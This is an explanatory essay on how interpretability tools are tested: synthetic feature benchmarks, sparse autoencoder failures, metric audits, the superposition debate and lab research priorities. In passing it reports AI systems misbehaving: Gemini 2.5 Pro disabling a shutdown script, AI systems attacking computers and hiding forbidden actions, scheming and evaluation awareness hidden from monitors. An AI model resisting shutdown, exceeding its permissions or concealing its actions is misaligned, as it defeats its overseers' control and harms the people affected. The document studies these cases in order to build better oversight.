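An ideal autoencoder would have one latent for each direction, and both would be active on the golden retriever text, with a total strength of 2. But the autoencoder could replace the second latent with one that points along (d + r)/√2. That latent can reconstruct the golden retriever text by itself, with a strength of √2, about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the penalty on total strength favours the second solution. Designs that limit the number of active latents also favour it, since it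 uses one latent instead of two.

For this to work, the "dog" latent has to switch off for golden retrievers. Its encoder can do that by reading the direction d − r, which gives 1 on the activation d and 1 − 1 = 0 on d + r. Anyone looking at the texts that activate this latent would see only dogs and would probably label it "dog". But it would miss every golden retriever if used as a detector, while a linear probe trained on examples of all breeds could read d.

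In the 2022 data, no feature was a special case of another, so absorption of this kind could not occur.

### Which failures appeared in the synthetic data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs at several levels of sparsity. No design had latents that detected the true features as well as linear probes did, which matches the probing results on Gemma and Llama. Designs with more active latents detected more of the true cases but produced more false positives, as researchers had also seen in language models.

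The benchmark also reproduced a mismatch between reconstruction and feature quality. The Matryoshka design had the best features of the five designs but reconstructed activations poorly. It has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups, which encourages it to learn general concepts first. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit whatever the earlier ones left over, had the best reconstructions but poor features. Both designs had shown the same pattern on language models.

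The synthetic data helped explain the Matching Pursuit result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which forces the features to overlap more. The other designs reconstructed the activations less well as the overlap grew. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better, although its latents matched the true features less closely. It seems to have exploited accidental overlaps between directions. On a language model, researchers can measure the reconstruction but not the match with true features, so this would have looked like an improvement.

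Someone with this benchmark in 2022 would have had good reason to expect latents to be worse detectors than probes. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built it after the failures on language models, and they included hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had shown that autoencoders struggle with them. Reproducing the failures was therefore easier than predicting them would have been. The main ranking stayed the same when they varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy, so it doesn't depend on one particular choice of settings.

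They also acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings. They estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but the real number of features could be very different. Some real concepts may not be single directions, and others may have structure that nobody has thought to include. The benchmark also contains no text, so it could not have shown that prompting would beat steering, or that a latent for "living room" would miss the same phrase in French.

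### Good reconstructions of the wrong features

Synthetic data can expose the weakness without hierarchy or correlation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used independent features, as in 2022, but put 3,200 of them in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension instead of two. On average, 20 features were active at a time, and the autoencoders had the right number of latents and the right sparsity.

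When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs tested explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. TopK differs from BatchTopK only in keeping exactly 20 latents for every sample, rather than an average of 20 across a batch.

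Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as they probably are in language. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A researcher who saw only the reconstruction scores would have thought the four designs were equally good.

Features may be harder to recover from this data than from a language model's activations. If all features are equally strong, the interference from k active features in n dimensions is typically about √(k/n) of a feature's own strength. That is √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 here, compared with about 0.21 in SynthSAEBench and 0.14 in the 2022 data. But TopK scored nearly perfectly, so recovery was possible, at least when the features were equally common.

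TopK did well on synthetic data, but when Korznikov and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2 2B, it had no clear advantage over versions of itself with random parts. They concluded that its earlier success was an artifact of the simplified data. Synthetic tests have also produced conflicting rankings of the designs. Matryoshka matched the true features worst of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues ran on SynthSAEBench, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best of their five. The two teams used different training settings and metrics, and TopK was not among the five. Synthetic tests therefore seem more reliable for warning that autoencoders in general miss features than for ranking particular designs.

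### Autoencoders with random parts

An earlier study had shown that autoencoders could get good scores on language models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the language model and randomising part of the autoencoder. They trained three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder has random latent directions that never change.
- The frozen encoder has random weights for deciding how strongly each latent responds, and training can adjust only the thresholds and the directions.
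- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and has to keep each one within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of where it began.

The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs. Probing accuracy is measured using the single best latent, and chance is 0.5. Causal editing tests whether replacing latents can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there.

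| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version's latents also scored nearly as high on automated interpretability as the trained version's, 0.88 against 0.90. The dictionary's size is one plausible reason for the good probing scores, because among 73,728 latents a few will match almost any concept by chance.

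Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard scores cannot certify that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. That seems right, but the soft-frozen version is only partly random. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature. The constraint lets training turn that direction by up to 37 degrees, which can bring it within 53 degrees of the feature, a cosine similarity of 0.6. This version may therefore have learned quite a lot about the real features. A stricter constraint, which requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the starting direction, allows a similarity to the feature of only about 0.3. It lowered the causal editing score to 0.68 and the probing accuracy to 0.64.

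The trained autoencoders also outperformed the frozen ones more often than the word "match" implies. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, they did better by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They did better in all 30 on reconstruction. Training evidently helps, but less than one would guess from a trained autoencoder's scores alone.

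### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 1,000 places with no real response would produce about 50 false positives.

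The paper gives a similar example from a language model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss as a statistical accident, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. That success does not show that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

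A random network is a kind of constructed model, because it is known to contain nothing learned in training. It is also easy to make at any size, unlike a compiled transformer. The paper proposes running every interpretability method on randomised versions of the network being studied and reporting how much the results differ from those on the original.

An explanation could pass this check and still be wrong, because incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. For example, four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance in Korznikov's data.

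### Using known features to test the tests

By 2026, most researchers who proposed a new autoencoder design compared it with older ones on SAEBench, a suite of tests for autoencoders trained on language models. David Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined whether the suite distinguishes good autoencoders from bad ones. In part of the audit, he trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and ran synthetic versions of three of the tests on them. Because he knew the true features, he could compare each test's ranking of the autoencoders with the correct ranking.

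Two of the tests build on SHIFT, the method for removing a classifier's gender bias. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two concepts always occur together, removes the latents most associated with the unwanted one, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one concept, such as a profession, and measures how much more this harms that probe than probes for related concepts.

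The table gives rank correlations with how closely the autoencoders' directions matched the true ones. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Test | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for a single feature (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
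| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At the usual setting of 10 latents, TPP's ranking of autoencoders was unrelated to the quality of their features. SCR did better at that setting, but when Chanin also tested it on a perfect autoencoder built from the true features, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. When SCR removed 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores.

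Chanin also trained four autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and tested them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Even at SCR's usual setting, scores fell for two of the four autoencoders. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either metric.

The most reliable test was a version of probing that used the 113 datasets assembled by Kantamneni and colleagues. When Chanin ran it several times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, the accuracy hardly changed, so a difference of 0.004 between two single-latent scores would have been meaningful. In SAEBench's original probing test, which uses five datasets, the difference would have to be about 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset test in the random-parts experiment, and the gap in probing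 accuracy between the fully trained autoencoder and the one with a frozen decoder was only 0.029. A better test might have separated the two more clearly, although each accuracy was an average over three runs, which is more precise than a single score.

Even the 113-dataset test did not reliably distinguish small variations of one design, which is what researchers usually want to compare. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and on several of the suite's tests, a different variant scored best in each round. Accuracy in probing for single features also reaches its maximum too early. With 16 latents, nearly all the synthetic autoencoders were more than 99% accurate, though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

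The audit doesn't require synthetic data to resemble a language model very closely, because a test that ranks a perfect autoencoder below flawed ones is suspect even if the data is simplified. The audit's results still depend somewhat on the settings. Across variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with feature quality at its usual setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin also could not audit the automated interpretability score or causal editing this way, since both need real text or a real language model.

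### Whether superposition was a misreading

SynthSAEBench and the toy data before it are built on the assumption that language models store features in superposition. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, disputes the evidence for this in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped produce some of that evidence in early research on the image classifier InceptionV1. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took this as a sign that the network packed unrelated concepts together. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a major obstacle to the early work and reports that sparse autoencoders could split some of them into clearer parts.

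Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes inhibit it. He argues that most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and expanded to related ones, like a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

He also retrained InceptionV1 with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. He then varied the network's size by a factor of 300. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, the neurons in the smaller versions should have mixed unrelated concepts. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than one kind of car.

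For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He says the figure depends on how strong an activation has to be to count and on what qualifies as "one thing". In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that he now puts the figure for that model at about 70%, based on a sample of 500 neurons. The model is the same, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

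*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder latents do, and used neurons to trace circuits. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and that neuron activity is predictable.

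In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", which is part of each answer. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

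Interpretability researchers were generally less impressed by Cammarata's essay than others were. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture, according to IBTimes UK (*Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher...*, 2026). Nanda thought Cammarata used too loose a definition of a single meaning, and that several of his examples still mixed concepts. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was also sceptical.

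The looseness matters because an abstract enough label can fit almost any collection of pictures. A label is more convincing if it predicts how the neuron will respond to something new, as "V shape" does for flames. Nanda also worried that researchers might understand a neuron's main function and still miss what it does in combination with others. In his example, as the Hindustan Times relates it, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks.

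Giving every neuron a single clear meaning would not remove superposition either. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that superposition is separate from polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features. A network with two neurons can store two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the features are perpendicular. The residual stream, where most of the autoencoders described so far were trained, can have superposition without polysemantic neurons. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons that all write to a stream with 1,600 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap even if each neuron has a single clear meaning.

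SynthSAEBench could therefore remain a reasonable imitation of the residual stream even if Cammarata is right about neurons. His work might also improve the benchmark, because measurements of how often real neurons are active, and which are active together, could replace some of the guessed settings.

In the second part of their study, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons from open models on practical tasks, choosing them by their descriptions and their effects on the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than trained classifiers. Results for sparse autoencoders were much the same, though neurons require no autoencoder. The neurons did better at steering, working about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

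## What researchers now think such tests are for, 2025 to 2026

### Tests with known answers

Researchers who build synthetic data and planted models argue that only such tests can show whether an explanation is right. Even the scores that researchers use in place of ground truth need this check. Chanin found that one popular score ranked flawed autoencoders above a perfect one, which he could build only because he knew the true features.

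The argument is stronger for tools that write their explanations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that training a natural language autoencoder does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. They could test the tool directly on a model whose hidden motive they knew. For Claude Opus 4.6, nobody knew the right answer, so they compared the tool's explanations with the results of other methods. Agreement between methods is good evidence, but the methods could share a mistake that a known answer would expose.

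Benchmark developers don't claim that a tool that passes is guaranteed to be useful on real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Sheshadri and colleagues want tools tested on many kinds of planted model because they don't know which kind is most realistic.

Known answers can also help to train a tool. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, describes a plan at the research organisation Transluce to build a model that answers questions about another model, such as whether it has a hidden objective. The oversight model would first learn from a large collection of experiments on the other model, then practise on many tasks with verified answers. Steinhardt wants people to have good reason to trust its answers. But users will mostly ask questions whose answers nobody can verify, and a tool may do worse on those than on the ones it practised.

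### Proxy tasks on real models

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now puts more weight on practical results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 1 December 2025) explains why the team stopped aiming for a near-complete account of how a network works. The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that matters for making very powerful AI go well, and looks for a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models and that tracks progress towards that goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the goal.

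The team acknowledges that this is much like Marks's idea of a downstream task. It added the North Star because it thinks a downstream task can show that an insight is true without showing that it is important.

The change came partly from the team's work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 the researchers tried to lower the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. They succeeded, but didn't know how low the error had to be or what a lower error would let anyone do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given a day after the post came out, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned far more from practical tasks, including the harmful-intent study. Nanda concluded that autoencoders are good for generating hypotheses about things nobody expected, but perform worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the researcher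 already knows which concept to detect or change.

The team's favourite example of useful interpretability is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers measured a misalignment rate of 0%, which rose to roughly 8% after they subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness. Autoencoders did no better in that audit than a simple steering vector.

Nanda and colleagues therefore advise trying the simplest methods first, whether or not they use a model's internals. In one of their earlier investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt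 to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its internals.

The team leaves toy models, tiny language models and constructed model organisms off its list of good places for open-ended research because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't occur in frontier models. It thinks such projects can still be excellent, but holds them to a higher standard. It praises Anthropic's auditing game as a test of understanding, despite the concern that some wins came from searching the training data.

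One of its suggestions is to test whether a tool can extract knowledge that a model still has but doesn't reveal because it was trained to refuse harmful requests. This avoids part of this problem because researchers would know what to look for without anyone having to plant it.

Google DeepMind's companion post says that interpretability is good for qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision. The team would therefore rather use it to investigate particular incidents than to prove that a model is safe. If a model added a security flaw to important monitoring code, for example, the team would want to find out whether it was scheming or confused. A tool for this purpose can miss a lot, but it must not falsely indicate a motive. A test on planted models can check for that error only if it includes some harmless models.

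A test can use a real model and still be a poor test. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", then fail to detect strategic deception.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, thinks it is much too early to give up on reverse-engineering. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal opinion, he compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment gives a little information, but together the results can be misleading. A proper debugger can quickly show that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a mechanistic account of a model would help in the same way when several hypotheses fit its behaviour, for example when it might be scheming.

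His other main reason is that future AI will probably be very different from today's. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they won't know when it is about to stop working.

Gao agrees that researchers need a way to measure progress, but doesn't think it has to be a practical task. For example, they could replace a model's activations with the values that an explanation predicts, and see whether the model still works as well. This test can be run on a real model, so it needs no constructed one. However, Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest such tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He adds that researchers have little incentive to use stricter tests, because these give less impressive results, which few people want to publish.

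Gao's own evidence comes from small models. The 2022 circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 used more than two dozen whole attention heads, with 64 channels each, and left the MLPs unexplained. Gao and his colleagues explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But he admits that the comparison is harder to make because they had trained new models from scratch to be easier to interpret. He expects that the method itself can't scale to frontier models, but hopes researchers could learn from an interpretable version of GPT-1 how to make an interpretable GPT-2. DeepMind's team is much less confident that lessons from such small models carry over.

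One reader replied that full understanding is impossible because no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. The reader also argued that even a reliable answer to a single question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. The reader saw little reason to call the project ambitious if Gao only wants explanations that are more robust than the alternatives. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that developers who train a model against a simple warning signal may teach it to hide the signal, whereas understanding the cause might let them fix it.

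*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using baselines to decide what to study. Interpretability takes extra effort, so if researchers keep only the methods that beat black-box ones, they will select for passing that test rather than for improving their understanding. This is a reasonable worry about which research gets done, but it gives a developer no reason to use a tool that performs worse than one requiring less effort.

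Nanda and colleagues accept some of this criticism. They think undirected research may well produce the most important discoveries, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be, but they claim that too many interpretability researchers already prefer it. A commenter thought their approach would discourage people from doing important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

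Cammarata's October 2026 essay gave the ambitious side new hope by extending his claim about readable neurons to models with up to trillions of parameters. Others doubt that it brings full understanding much closer. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Gao was also unexcited, according to a social media post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*.

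### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. It now focuses more on research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

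One reason Lindsey gives is that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect later models.

Another reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the models were "thinking".

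These reasons concern what Anthropic needs now, and the second is about the decline of a competing black-box method. None is that tools failed to carry over from constructed models. DeepMind's team cites disappointing results, but those it describes, such as the ones on harmful intent and unlearning, came from trained language models. The team also says that its view of the field's progress was not decisive, and that the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems likely to have more impact.

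Anthropic's shift could make tests with known answers more important. If a monitor reports a thought that a model never wrote down, the transcript may not show whether the report is true. Testing the monitor on planted behaviours is one of the few ways to find out how often it is wrong.

### What a passed test is worth

How much a pass should raise confidence in a method depends on how many useless methods also pass. Suppose, as a made-up example, that researchers develop 1,000 methods, that 300 of them would be useful on a frontier model, and that 90% of those 300 pass a test on a constructed model. Then 270 useful methods pass and 30 fail.

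| | Useless methods pass 60% of the time | Useless methods pass 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Useful methods that pass | 270 | 270 |
| Useless methods that pass | 420 | 140 |
| Chance of being useful after a pass | 39% | 66% |
| Chance of being useful after a failure | 10% | 5% |

The general formula is

P(useful | pass) = p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)·f]

where p is the share of all methods that are useful, s is the pass rate of useful methods and f is the pass rate of useless ones. In the first column this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%.

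In that column, passing the test raises the chance only from 30% to 39%, while failing lowers it to about 10%. Researchers can therefore be right to reject methods that fail an easy test, without having much reason to be excited about methods that pass it. Reconstruction scores probably resemble the easy test, because autoencoders that miss nearly all the true features can still score well.

On a harder test, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. If only 50% of useful methods and 5% of useless ones passed, a pass would raise the chance that a method is useful to 81%, but a failure would lower it only to 18%. Dropping every method that failed would discard half of the useful ones.

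Passing several easy tests can be as informative as passing a harder one, but only if the tests have different weaknesses. Passing two independent tests like the one in the first column would raise the chance to 49%. If both tests used models planted in the same way, a tool that exploits the traces of that method would pass both, and the second pass would add almost no evidence. This is a good reason to use several planting methods.

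### Why nobody knows the real rates

To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need a list of methods with each one's results on a constructed model and on a frontier model in use. The list would be short because there are only a few distinct families of tools. Counting every new autoencoder design separately would not help much, since similar designs tend to succeed or fail together. Even if five out of six methods known to be useful had passed tests on constructed models, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate would run from about 36% to almost 100%.

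The published results are also a biased sample. If researchers published all 270 frontier-model successes among the 690 methods that pass the easier test, but only a quarter of the 420 failures, readers would see 270 successes and 105 failures. Of the methods that pass, 72% would appear useful, when the true figure is 39%. DeepMind and others did publish negative results on sparse autoencoders, so the bias isn't total, but nobody knows how many failures went unreported.

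Dropping methods that fail early causes a different problem. Nanda and colleagues aim to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and drop it if they see no early evidence that it is. This saves time, but if a team applied the rule to a test on a constructed model, nobody would try the failed methods on a frontier model. In the example, nobody would discover that 30 of the failed methods were useful. The only methods known to be useful would be the 270 that passed, so the test would seem to catch every useful method.

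Some useful tools were never tested on constructed models. Google validated its misuse probes for Gemini on labelled prompts, and researchers applied attribution graphs directly to trained language models. The success of these tools therefore gives no evidence of how well performance on a constructed model predicts usefulness.

The tasks also usually change between the two steps. On synthetic data, researchers asked whether sparse autoencoders recovered the true directions. On real models, they asked whether the latents could detect harmful requests, steer a model's writing or suggest new hypotheses, and the answers differed. Anyone filling in the list would have to decide whether autoencoders count as useful, which Nanda says depends on the task. The baseline matters too, because a tool that was less effective than reading a model's written reasoning in 2025 could become the better option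 if models write down less of their reasoning.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the kind of comparison that would help, but for behavioural tests rather than interpretability tools. OpenAI compared how often its models respected warnings in tests and in production. Models that often thought about what a test was for respected warnings more often in production than in similar tests, so the tests underestimated how well those models would behave. But models with better scores still tended to behave better in production, so the scores were useful for comparing models. OpenAI could learn this because it had measured the same behaviour in both settings. An equivalent study of interpretability tools would run the same tools on the same task in both planted models and frontier models, including the tools that had failed on the planted ones.
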